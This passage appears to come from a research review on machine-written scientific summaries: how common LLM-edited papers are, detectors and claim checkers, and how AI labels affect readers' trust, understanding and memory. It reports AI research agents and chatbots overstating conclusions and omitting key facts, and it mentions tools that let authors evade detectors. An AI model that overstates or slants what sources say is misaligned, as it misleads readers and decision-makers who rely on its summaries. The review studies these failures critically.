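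Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for many words at once. They started with 379 words that models favour and counted the papers that contained at least one word from a chosen set. If the set is large enough, nearly every model-edited paper will contain one of its words, so the unknown frequency is close to 100% and the lower bound is close to the true share. If the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper will contain one too, leaving no increase to measure. The researchers therefore tried sets of different sizes, discarded the unreliable results and kept the highest estimate.

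By this method, 89% of papers showed signs of model use in December 2025, plus or minus about three percentage points. The average was 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Long sections give authors more chances to use a model, so Holzwarth and colleagues also compared random passages of 255 words.

| Part of the paper, December 2025 | Signs anywhere in it | Signs in a random 255-word passage |
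|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All four main sections together | 89% | 40% |

The last row shows that the headline figure is easy to misread. Nearly nine in ten papers contained signs of a language model somewhere, but only four in ten passages did.

For all of 2025, the estimates were highest for papers from South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%), and lowest for those from the United Kingdom (28%). The estimate for the United States was 39%. Countries where most people speak English as their first language averaged 37%, while other countries averaged 72%, which fits the idea that many authors use models for help with English. Some of these figures may be too low because the researchers used the same set of words for every country.

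The method depends on projecting what people would have written without language models. Scientists may have picked up "delves" from reading machine text, which would make the estimate too high, or started to avoid it, which would make the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But they gave the simulation the correct human word frequencies, so the result doesn't show whether the projection is accurate. Surveys offer some independent support. In one from mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

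The estimate also can't show what the models did. It counts a paper once whether a model wrote the whole discussion or only fixed the grammar and added a few of the favoured words. It leaves out a paper whose analysis came entirely from a model if a person wrote it up in their own plain words.

### Origin as a stand-in for quality

If nine in ten biomedical papers show signs of a language model, those signs can't be used to separate good papers from bad ones. An editor who rejected every paper that had them would turn away most of the literature, including most of the good work.

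The amount of machine text is a little more informative. Papers with high detector scores did worse at *Organization Science*, though the difference was not significant among papers by the same author. The score would become less useful if journals rejected papers because of it, since the authors with the most to hide could use an evasion tool. Pratama recommends that journals assume some machine editing in every manuscript and judge the research instead.

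### Checking the claims instead

Whether a summary is right matters more to a reader than who wrote it. Software can also help with this by comparing a text's claims with the evidence behind them. The same check works for human-written and machine-written text, and a false claim is still false after it has been reworded.

Plain-language summaries are difficult for software to check because good ones contain information that isn't in the paper's abstract. For *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), specialists reviewed 200 summaries that scientists had written of their own research for the public. They found that 44% of the sentences added an explanation, such as what a bronchodilator is, and they could not verify two thirds of these against the abstract. A checker that accepted only what the abstract says would therefore reject about 29% of all the sentences. You and Guo's software first classifies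 each sentence as simplifying the abstract or adding an explanation, then looks up the explanations in medical reference works.

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) look for exaggeration by comparing claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the text, tables and figures in the rest of the paper. They had eight language models rate 10,641 claims from machine-learning papers for overstatement, then trained another model on the ratings. Two specialists rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the software was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. This is promising, but 30 claims is a small sample, and the agreement is far too low to let the software decide alone.

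Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, apply a similar idea to research reports that AI systems write from many sources. One model searches the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A third scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). In every test, across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions were materially too strong. The share was 25–27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. These reports are harder to write than a summary of one paper, and the judge was a language model, but the results show that overstatement has continued since Peters and Chin-Yee tested models in early 2025.

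Editors could also check whether a manuscript describes the papers it cites correctly. *RefVerifier* (2026) presents a tool that does this in a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, but its verdicts matched the reference judgements only 71% of the time. At that rate, an editor could expect 14 or 15 mismatches in a manuscript that makes 50 claims about cited papers. The tool also needs the full text of the cited papers, many of which are behind paywalls.

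Claim checkers, like detectors, can be wrong about most of what they flag when the problem they look for is rare. If 50 of 1,000 claims are overstated, a checker that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 140 claims, of which 95 are fine. But an editor can settle each case by reading the passage in the paper that the checker points to, and an author can correct a claim that is too strong. A detector gives only a score and, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out, can't cite any evidence for its verdict, so an author whom it wrongly flags has nothing specific to rebut.

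## Whether readers recognise machine-written summaries and trust them

Most readers have only a summary's text and their own judgement to go on, while an editor can also run it through a detector or a claim checker. Researchers have tested whether people can tell if a person or a machine wrote an unlabelled summary, and whether knowing the source of a text changes how much they trust it.

### Guessing who wrote an abstract

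Akpinar and colleagues tested 69 people with training in machine learning. More than 80% held a doctorate or were working towards one, and all had used language models. The test used the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers from October 2019 to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Each abstract came in three versions: the authors' original, one that a language model wrote from the rest of the paper, and the model's revision of the original.

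Each person assessed abstracts from three papers. The researchers told 36 people which version they were reading, and the other 33 had to guess.

| Actual version | Guessed machine-written | Guessed human-written | Guessed machine-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | **3** | 20 | 10 |
| Human-written | 3 | **14** | 15 |
| Machine-edited | 4 | 11 | **18** |

Only 35 of the 98 guesses (36%) were right, compared with 33% expected from guessing at random. The readers recognised three of the 33 machine-written abstracts and thought that people had written 20 of them without help. They thought the same of only 14 of the 32 human-written abstracts, although chance could explain a difference this small.

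They did no better at the easier question of whether a model had been involved at all, on which 49 of the 98 guesses were right. Answering "yes" every time would have got 66 right, because two of the three versions involved a model.

The readers were moderately confident, averaging about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. They were no less confident about the machine-written abstracts, where they made the most mistakes.

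The readers' explanations show that they relied on unreliable clues. One reader praised a machine-written abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher". Another blamed a model for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in an abstract that a person had written. Several treated missing results as a sign of machine writing, but human authors leave out results too. One reader took the numbers in an abstract as a sign of a human author and was right, but a model that has the whole paper can copy its numbers.

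Awkward English was another poor clue. One reader thought a human-written abstract came from a non-native speaker, then decided a model might have written it. Readers, like detectors, can therefore be suspicious of researchers who write in a second language.

These results come from a small sample and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Text from a stronger model might be harder to recognise, or it might have patterns that regular users have learned to spot. But other readers have also had trouble recognising machine-written summaries. The assessors in the Cochrane trial recognised few of ChatGPT's. Markowitz found that members of the public agreed more strongly, on a seven-point scale, that a human had written GPT-4's summaries (4.80) than that a human had written the scientists' own (4.29). They seem to have associated complicated writing with machines.

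### Ratings when readers don't know

Markowitz mainly wanted to test whether simpler summaries improve people's opinion of scientists. In one experiment, 274 Americans each read three short statements about papers in *PNAS*, some written by the papers' authors and some by GPT-4. They then rated the scientist they thought had written each one. In a second experiment, 250 other people each read five statements. The table gives average ratings out of seven.

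| Rating of the scientist | First experiment: GPT-4's text / authors' text | Second experiment: GPT-4's text / authors' text |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 4.72 / 4.47 | 4.81 / 4.73 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.70 / 4.42 | 4.71 / 4.64 |
| Intelligence | 5.00 / 5.15 | 5.07 / 5.24 |

All three differences in the first experiment were statistically significant but small. The choice of text explained 1.1% of the variation in ratings of credibility, 1.5% in ratings of trustworthiness and 0.5% in ratings of intelligence.

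The second experiment partly repeated the first, but only the lower rating for intelligence replicated. The gains in credibility and trustworthiness shrank to about a third or less and were no longer significant. One likely reason is the choice of texts. Markowitz picked pairs in which GPT-4 used common words far more often than the authors did, with the five most extreme pairs in the first experiment and the 20 most extreme in the second. An average pair would probably show an even smaller effect.

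These experiments therefore only weakly support Markowitz's hope that simpler summaries could restore trust in science. The evidence that readers understood the simpler texts better is stronger, although which text they read explained only 1.7% of the variation in their comprehension scores.

The readers in both experiments didn't know about the machine authorship, so neither experiment tests how people react to it. The readers were responding to simpler writing, and a scientist who wrote just as simply might have got the same ratings.

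### Ratings when readers do know

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether readers' trust depends on knowing if a machine wrote the abstract. Readers rated their agreement with six statements about trust, such as "Based on the abstract, I trust the research". The table shows the average ratings on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Version | Authorship hidden | Authorship disclosed | Difference |
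|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Machine-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust in all three versions, but their statistics don't establish this. They tested whether each average differed significantly from zero, the neutral answer. All three did when readers knew the authorship, and none did when readers had to guess. But the researchers report no test comparing the two groups. For machine-written abstracts, the two groups' averages were practically the same (0.51 and 0.54) but fell on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

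The increase for human-written abstracts also can't be a reward for admitting AI use, because their authors hadn't used AI. Learning that a person had written the text may have reassured those readers.

Machine-written abstracts had the highest trust rating when authorship was hidden and the lowest when it was disclosed. If these differences are real, disclosure raised trust in abstracts that a person wrote or helped write and did not change trust in machine-written ones. Readers' choices among the three versions of an abstract fit this interpretation. Those who knew the authorship chose the machine-edited version 55% of the time, while those who didn't had no significant preference.

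Other researchers have found that people trust someone less after that person admits to using AI (Schilke and Reimann, 2025, *The Transparency Dilemma*). The result was consistent across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In one experiment, described by Glessmer (2025), students trusted a teacher less if the teacher admitted grading a test with AI than if the teacher had used a teaching assistant or said nothing.

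The loss of trust occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann found that people were trusted even less when someone else exposed their use of AI. A scientist who has a model write a summary therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it, but risks a bigger loss of trust if a colleague finds out.

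Schilke and Reimann think people trust someone less after learning that they used AI because they see it as a less legitimate, or proper, way of working. In a follow-up experiment, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), people who learned that someone had used AI thought the person's way of working was less typical and the person was less committed and less authentic. If they are right, the loss of trust may shrink as AI use becomes normal, but the University of Arizona says it is unclear whether that will happen.

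### Labels on science texts

Grading a test is very different from summarising a paper. Some experiments are more relevant to summaries because they give everyone the same science text and change only the label.

Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2024), in *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, showed 734 people a science article written by a GPT model and labelled as the work of either an AI or a human. They report that the AI label lowered the credibility of the text by 0.36 standard deviations and that of its supposed author by 0.24. The 0.36 difference is modest. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the human label would rate the text as more credible about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

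In *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl (2025) tested AI labels on text written by experts. Their 1,029 German participants read an argument for flu vaccination taken from German health institutions. One group saw a label naming ChatGPT as the author, a second saw one naming Germany's standing committee on vaccination, and a third saw one naming the committee working with ChatGPT. A fourth group saw no label.

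On a five-point scale, people rated the argument 0.40 points stronger with the committee's label, and 0.22 points stronger with no label, than with ChatGPT's label. More than half of the 0.40-point gap therefore reflects a penalty for AI. The rest may be a bonus for the experts, although that part was not significant. Ratings of whether the argument was correct followed the same order. The label that named both the committee and ChatGPT did significantly worse than the committee's alone and no better than ChatGPT's, so these readers gave no detectable credit for expert involvement once AI was mentioned. Akpinar's readers, in contrast, liked machine-edited abstracts best when they knew the authorship.

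A more recent German experiment found that labelling a text as machine-written lowered readers' trust in it only slightly, if at all. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 people read a short text by ChatGPT on diets, supplements or snacks. Half saw a note underneath saying that ChatGPT had written it. They rated the text's trustworthiness at 5.21 out of 7, compared with 5.38 among those who saw no note. The difference of 0.14 standard deviations was not quite statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to twice that size.

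Many people missed the note. Of the 383 who were shown it, only 135 (35%) could afterwards name ChatGPT or AI as the author. Beckmann and colleagues, by contrast, excluded 130 people who couldn't correctly recall their label, so their result describes readers who had paid attention. If a label lowers trust by 0.36 standard deviations among the 35% who notice it and has no effect on the others, the average drop is 0.13, almost exactly what König and colleagues found.

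That calculation may make the results look more compatible than they are. When König and colleagues accounted for who had noticed the note, trust still didn't differ significantly, although a drop of 0.36 among those who noticed it would probably have shown up. Perhaps these people were better educated and knew more about nutrition. They may have been more willing to trust an accurate text in the first place, which would hide a drop.

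Experiments on news are just as mixed. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviews 47 studies of how audiences react to AI in journalism. The table counts the studies that reported a usable comparison between news attributed to AI and news attributed to journalists.

| Outcome | AI did better | No difference | Mixed | AI did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (28 studies) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
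| Trust (15 studies) | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A count like this is a rough guide, because it gives a study too small to detect an effect the same weight as a large one. It may also contain a coding error. Licenji and Hoxha list one experiment as finding no effect on credibility when the same GPT-written text was labelled as either AI or human work. Their description fits Henestrosa and Kimmerle's experiment, which found a drop in credibility. Still, the review makes it hard to argue that an AI label always does damage.

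### Trust in the text, the author and the finding

Studies disagree partly because they ask people about different things. Someone can believe a summary and still think less of the scientist who had a machine write it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which readers found articles with an AI label less trustworthy, even though they rated the same articles as accurate and fair. Licenji and Hoxha's counts also show this difference. Attributing a story to AI raised its credibility about as often as it lowered it, but never clearly increased trust, which the studies often measured as trust in the author or news outlet.

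Schilke and Reimann asked about the person who used AI, so their findings apply best to a scientist or publisher who admits using it. Markowitz also asked about the scientist, but without mentioning AI. Akpinar and colleagues combined questions about the abstract with questions about the research behind it, so their ratings can't show whether readers trusted the abstract or the research. What the studies asked about doesn't explain everything, however. In Henestrosa and Kimmerle's experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of the text more than ratings of the author.

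Readers also differ in their attitudes to AI. Akpinar and colleagues sorted their readers into three groups: about 39% were positive about language models and strongly in favour of disclosure, 35% were positive but opposed to making disclosure a general rule, and 26% were sceptical of what the models can do. People who see disclosure as a professional duty may well reward it. In the experiment by Beckmann and colleagues, about half of the participants had never used a tool such as ChatGPT.

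The evidence conflicts on whether readers who like AI penalise a text less for being labelled as AI-written. Beckmann and colleagues found that the label did as much damage among people who trusted AI as among those who didn't, but Schilke and Reimann found a smaller penalty among people who liked technology. Trust in science made a difference in the study by Beckmann and colleagues, where people who trusted science more saw a bigger gap between the committee's argument and ChatGPT's.

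People's answers to general questions about AI are a poor guide to how they will rate a particular text. Beckmann's participants gave science an average trust rating of 4.19 out of five, the vaccination committee 3.62 and AI 2.32. König's participants gave the texts with a ChatGPT note an average trust rating of 5.21 out of seven. On a scale from 0 to 100, these ratings are equivalent to 33 for AI and 70 for the labelled texts. The two samples differed, and many people missed the note, but much of this gap probably arises because one group judged AI in general and the other judged a clear paragraph about snacks. A survey showing that most people distrust AI therefore wouldn't show that they distrust the machine-written summaries they read.

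How readers judge an AI label also depends on the comparison text. The label looks worse next to a text credited to a respected committee than next to one with no named author. Markowitz compared two different texts, one much simpler than the other, so readers could have preferred the better text whoever wrote it. Readers may also stop treating a missing label as neutral. If they come to suspect that a model wrote most unlabelled texts, they will learn little from an AI label, and a label promising a human author will stand out more.

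Readers have to guess what "AI" means on a label. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports that people rated headlines with an AI label lower because they assumed that no human had supervised the work. More detail doesn't necessarily help. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, discusses an experiment in which long notes about human oversight and editorial responsibility lowered trust and one-line labels didn't. The experiment had only 34 participants, so it can't settle how much a label should explain.

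### Trust that tracks accuracy

Greater trust helps readers only if the text is accurate. Markowitz's readers gave higher credibility ratings in the first experiment, but no expert had checked whether GPT-4's statements matched the papers. König and colleagues used only texts that a nutrition scientist had found correct, so any loss of trust would have been a mistake, and their experiment couldn't show whether a label helps readers catch inaccurate texts.

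In an experiment in China, 433 people rated short posts about food safety and health, all written by GPT-4 and half of them false. Some posts carried a red warning that software had identified the content as AI-generated. The warning made true posts less credible and false posts more credible, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Lin, one of the researchers, suggested that people see machines as objective and so find a false post more credible when told a machine wrote it.

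A simpler explanation is that the warning made people less sure of their first impressions. The researchers had chosen false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5 out of five for credibility in an earlier test, and true posts that scored above 3.5, so greater uncertainty would move both ratings towards the middle. Errors in research summaries are usually harder to spot than health rumours, so readers may have no correct first impression for a label to weaken.

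Theory also doesn't settle whether labelling a summary as machine-written would raise or lower readers' trust. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) describes two opposing tendencies, neither of which depends on whether the text is correct. People avoid relying on machines, especially after seeing them make a mistake, but they also assume that machines are free of bias and hidden motives.

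To measure whether readers' trust in a summary matches its accuracy, researchers could ask them for the probability that the paper supports a particular claim in the summary. The penalty for each answer would be the squared difference between that probability and the correct value, which is 1 if the paper supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A reader who answers 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the paper supports the claim and 0.64 if it doesn't. Readers minimise their expected penalty by giving the probability they actually believe, so researchers could pay a bonus for low penalties without encouraging bluffing.

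The next table shows how a label might change the results if papers support 80% of the claims. The numbers are invented.

| Effect of the label | Average answer for supported claims | Average answer for unsupported claims | Average penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| General distrust | 60% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Closer reading | 80% | 40% | 0.06 |
| Less trust in true claims, more in false ones | 70% | 90% | 0.23 |

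For simplicity, the table assumes that all readers in a row give the same answers. An ordinary trust rating would show only whether readers became more or less trusting on average. General distrust and closer reading both lower the average answer, so such a rating could make them look much the same. The penalty distinguishes them because, in this example, general distrust makes readers less accurate while closer reading makes them much more accurate.

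General distrust can be justified, however. If papers supported only 60% of the claims, readers who always answered 60% would have an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.28 for those who always answered 80%. Whether a label that lowers trust in all summaries helps readers therefore depends on how often the labelled summaries are wrong. An audit like the one ACM has promised could measure that error rate, which is needed to judge how much trust ACM's summaries deserve.

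The experiment could reuse the summaries from the accuracy test proposed earlier, once specialists had checked their claims. It would then include the kind of subtle overstatements that readers meet in practice. The readers should include specialists in the field, scientists from other fields and members of the public, because a label might help one group and mislead another. Each reader would see some summaries with a label and some without. One of the labels would mark machine-written summaries that an author had checked.

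To avoid deceiving anyone about who wrote a text, the researchers could use only truthful labels and leave them off at random. They should also ask readers at the end whether they noticed the labels, but keep those who didn't in the analysis, because people overlook labels in ordinary reading too.

Studies should ask readers separately about their trust in the author and their trust in AI generally. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025) similarly measures general trust in AI-written information separately from reliance on a specific false claim. Readers may accept or reject a particular falsehood regardless of how much they trust AI-written text in general.

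The main result would be the change in the gap between readers' answers for supported and unsupported claims. If that gap has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across readers, and each reader sees only one type of label, researchers would need roughly 390 readers per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five points. They would also need dozens of summaries, because an experiment with a single text, like Beckmann's or Henestrosa and Kimmerle's, can't show whether its result depends on that text.

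## What readers understand, remember and act on

A reader can find a summary clear and trustworthy and still misunderstand the study. Researchers therefore have to test what people learned from the summary, what they remember later and what they decide to do. They also have to separate the effect of errors from the effect of machine authorship, because a wrong summary misleads people whether a person or a machine wrote it.

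### Summaries that only seem clear

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested understanding directly in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 abstracts from biomedical journals, each with a human-written plain-language summary. GPT-4 then wrote six more summaries of each abstract, using a different prompt for each. Four prompts stressed a single quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one stressed all four, and one stressed none.

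The readers were 150 Americans without medical training, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They didn't know who had written the summaries. They answered three multiple-choice questions about each one, covering the study's motivation, methods and main results, and later wrote down what they remembered without looking at the text.

Readers rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human ones, but they answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones, although readability formulas scored GPT-4's as easier. The human summaries were shorter overall, which may have helped.

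This result is a useful warning against relying on ratings, but it is less solid than it looks. Guo and colleagues write that each participant evaluated only one of the seven versions, which works out at about 21 people per version. The study compared readers of each of the six machine versions with the same small group who had read the human summaries. If that group was unusually careful, every machine version would have looked worse.

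Some participants were clearly careless. The table groups responses by how well readers said they knew the topic. The last row shows the results expected from guessing if each question had four options.

| Reader's own description | None right | One right | Two right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never encountered the topic | 13% | 34% | 36% | 17% |
| Somewhat familiar | 12% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
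| Expert | 51% | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| Guessing | 42% | 42% | 14% | 2% |

The study excluded anyone with medical training, yet some participants described themselves as experts, and these people did about as well as someone guessing. They may have been clicking through the task for the $1 per summary, which is a simpler explanation than the overconfidence Guo and colleagues suggest. Careless answers would hide a real difference between the versions if they were spread evenly, and could create a false one if they were concentrated in a few versions.

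The questions may also have favoured the human summaries. Another language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and Guo and colleagues don't say whether it worked from the abstracts or from the human summaries. If it used the human summaries, they contained every answer, and a machine-written summary that chose other details would lose marks however clear it was. A summary that skipped the methods could also lose a third of the marks. *ReLay*, which compares expert summaries with personalised machine-written ones, left out questions about methods because its authors thought these mattered less to lay readers.

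However, readers who rated a summary's faithfulness one standard deviation higher scored about four percentage points better on the questions. The link was similar for the other ratings, including ratings of whether the summary added useful background. Readers who understand a text probably tend to rate it well, so ratings can reflect understanding without showing which of two summaries explains a study better.

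In other experiments, readers did better with machine-written text. Markowitz's readers understood GPT-4's simpler statements better than those by scientists, which were barely simpler than the abstracts. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read machine-written summaries of historical events scored significantly higher on knowledge tests than people who read experts' blog posts in one experiment or Wikipedia articles in another. Guo and colleagues made the hardest comparison of the three, because people had written their human texts specifically to explain research to lay readers. The results suggest that a machine-written summary can easily improve on a text that wasn't written for its reader, but may not improve on one that was.

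In Karell and colleagues' experiments, the advantage appeared whether or not readers knew that a machine had written the summary, and also when the summary was politically biased. Readers can evidently learn facts well from a slanted text, so a good score on a knowledge test doesn't show that the summary was fair.

### What readers ask for

Researchers can ask the intended readers what they need from a summary if readability formulas can't identify a good one. Wade, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI*, held workshops in Louisville, Kentucky, with 97 people who lived with local problems such as air pollution. Most were high school students. The participants discussed summaries that GPT-4o had written of three papers, using three different prompts.

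Adults on a community advisory board read research summaries generated from three prompts. The first prompt specified 600 words of continuous prose. Board members found the result long and dense, and some said it felt like a condensed research paper. The second specified 300 words in bullet points, which were easier to skim but seemed disconnected and too simple. Members preferred the third, which specified headings, key findings and definitions of technical terms. They wanted the summary to define terms before presenting the findings, run to 300 to 400 words, and explain what the research meant for their own community.

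The last request is hard to meet with a general prompt. Wade and colleagues give the example of a summary that reports a link between air pollution and heart disease but omits that the study took place in a mostly Black neighbourhood with heavy industrial emissions. Such a summary could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the fact that mattered most to the residents.

The workshops recorded what people liked but did not measure what they understood. The third prompt told the model to leave out the paper's methods and results sections but asked for the main findings. A summary written this way might please the people in Louisville but do badly on Guo and colleagues' question about methods. Readers in both studies valued added explanation. Wade and colleagues revised the prompt again after the workshops but did not systematically test the final version.

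### How broadly readers take a claim

Even a reader who understands every word of a summary may apply the finding to too many people. Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models often turn specific findings into generic claims. An example of a generic claim is "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which leaves out how many patients benefit.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues tested how different groups read generic claims. They recruited 192 lay readers (people without a postgraduate degree) and 240 people with one, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person rated 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent papers, with six phrased as generic claims, six in the past tense, and six with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests that". The researchers also ran 50 chats each with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek.

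The ratings used five-point scales. For breadth, the scale ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The table shows how far each group's ratings differed from those of lay readers, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Group | Breadth | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32* | −0.22* |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48* | −0.24* |
| Other scientists | −0.23 | −0.12 |
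| Other experts | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25* | +1.05* |
| DeepSeek | +0.53* | +0.69* |

Lay readers took the claims as broader and more credible than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and both models took them as broader and more credible still. The study provides little evidence about scientists in general because it included only 20 other scientists and 19 other experts, too few to reliably detect a difference of this size.

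The figures in the table are probably averages across all three wordings, although the paper presents them as differences in how people read generic claims. They are almost identical to the figures it gives for the three wordings combined, yet its other results imply that the gap depends on the wording. If they are averages, psychologists rated generic claims only about 0.10 points narrower than lay readers did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.37 points narrower.

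The gap between lay readers and specialists was wider for past-tense claims, by 0.49 points for psychologists and 0.24 for biomedical researchers. Specialists read "statins reduced the risk" as mostly about the patients in the study, and lay readers were less inclined to. This weakens Peters and Chin-Yee's earlier advice that models should report results in the past tense. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) also weakens that advice, because its readers found generic headlines slightly broader than headlines with the word "some" but no broader than headlines in the past tense. Naming the people studied, such as adults over 60 with heart disease, would probably limit the claim more clearly than changing the tense.

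These results don't prove that lay readers were wrong. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, and some claims, including the one about statins, are supported by far more evidence than a single paper. Someone who believes that statins work may know about evidence that isn't in the sentence. DeepSeek often justified its high ratings by citing related findings.

People wrote all 18 conclusions, so readers can overextend a claim even when no machine is involved. A model makes this more likely if it writes generic claims where a person would have been more careful. The researchers also asked people and chatbots which wording best suits a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 26 of 50 chats. Of the people who made a choice, 6% chose that wording and 64% preferred "this study suggests". DeepSeek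 chose the generic wording in two chats, so language models in general do not share ChatGPT-5's tendency.

### What a wrong summary does to memory

Some readers already know the material and use a summary to refresh their memory. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested what happens when that summary is wrong, in an experiment described in SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). The experiment used a short animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian, so the results bear only indirectly on research summaries.

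Participants watched one of two versions of a video, which differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later they read a summary of the video and took a 12-question memory test with two options per question. Some summaries named the right sign and others the wrong one. Among the 328 adults in the analysis, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

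A gap of 39 percentage points is large, but it doesn't show that the summaries erased people's memories. Suppose that half of the viewers remembered the sign and the other half never noticed it, so they answered from the summary. Viewers given a correct summary would score 100% and those given an incorrect one would score 50%, without anyone's memory having changed. Other viewers may have remembered the sign correctly but trusted the summary more than their own memory. Viewers misled in any of these ways still give the wrong answer, so the distinction matters more to psychologists than to anyone relying on those answers.

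The false detail explains the gap, not the use of AI, because both groups read AI-generated text and the researchers had edited the misleading summaries to insert the wrong sign. SmarterArticles also describes the work this experiment was modelled on, a 1978 series by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns with 1,242 participants. They showed people slides of a similar accident and then gave some of them a false detail about the sign, which made their later answers less accurate. Misleading information reduced accuracy more when people received it just before the test than just after the slides. Sim and colleagues also presented their summaries in the same session as the test, so their gap may be near the largest that such an error can cause.

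Using a machine matters more to how often such errors occur. Before the memory test, Sim and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise the two videos ten times each. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. They used only two short clips and a single prompt, and describing a video is a different task from summarising a paper, so the figure is weak evidence of how often research summaries omit the main result.

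Most readers of a research summary have never seen the study, so they have no memory of it to distort. An exception is a scientist who read the paper last year and checks a summary before citing it. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment fairly close to this case. Participants read an article, then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and conversations had false points mixed in. Finally, participants had to say which points had appeared in the original article. As the headline indicates, misleading conversations could create false memories. A scientist who chats with a program about a half-remembered paper may run the same risk.

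### From a summary to a decision

False beliefs do the most harm when people act on them, but most of the evidence on how people act on them comes from material other than research summaries. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians used the suggestions. The group with the flawed advice did significantly worse on diagnostic reasoning, even though all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

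The trial shows that training and expertise don't fully protect a reader from false advice. As in the memory experiment, the two groups' texts differed in accuracy but not in who wrote them, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have been more or less suspicious of the same mistakes from a colleague. A research summary is also further from a decision than the advice in the trial, because it reports a study without saying what to do about a particular patient.

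Lay readers have similar trouble recognising poor advice. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports that 300 people could not reliably tell a language model's answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. They rated even the model's answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy about as highly as the doctors' answers.

Readers who find one obvious error in a text should check the rest. *The Verification Gap* surveyed medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan about what they would do after finding one fabricated reference in machine-written text. More than half (54.2%) said they would continue using the content, and only 26.5% said they would check all the rest. The question was hypothetical, and people may be more or less careful in their own work. But a fabricated reference is among the easiest errors to confirm, so readers who don't check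 further after finding one will probably not look for a claim that is slightly too broad.

A summary can also change a decision without containing an obvious error. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which people said they would buy a product in 52% of cases after reading the original reviews and in 84% after reading AI-generated summaries. The researchers attributed the difference to subtle changes in framing. The same mechanism could easily apply to research, where a summary may keep a drug's benefit and drop the caveats that would have made a reader hesitate. However, a shopper's stated intention to buy headphones is weak evidence about a patient's choice of treatment. The study also compared the AI summaries only with the original reviews, so it doesn't show whether human-written summaries would have been less flattering.

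### Wrong text and machine text

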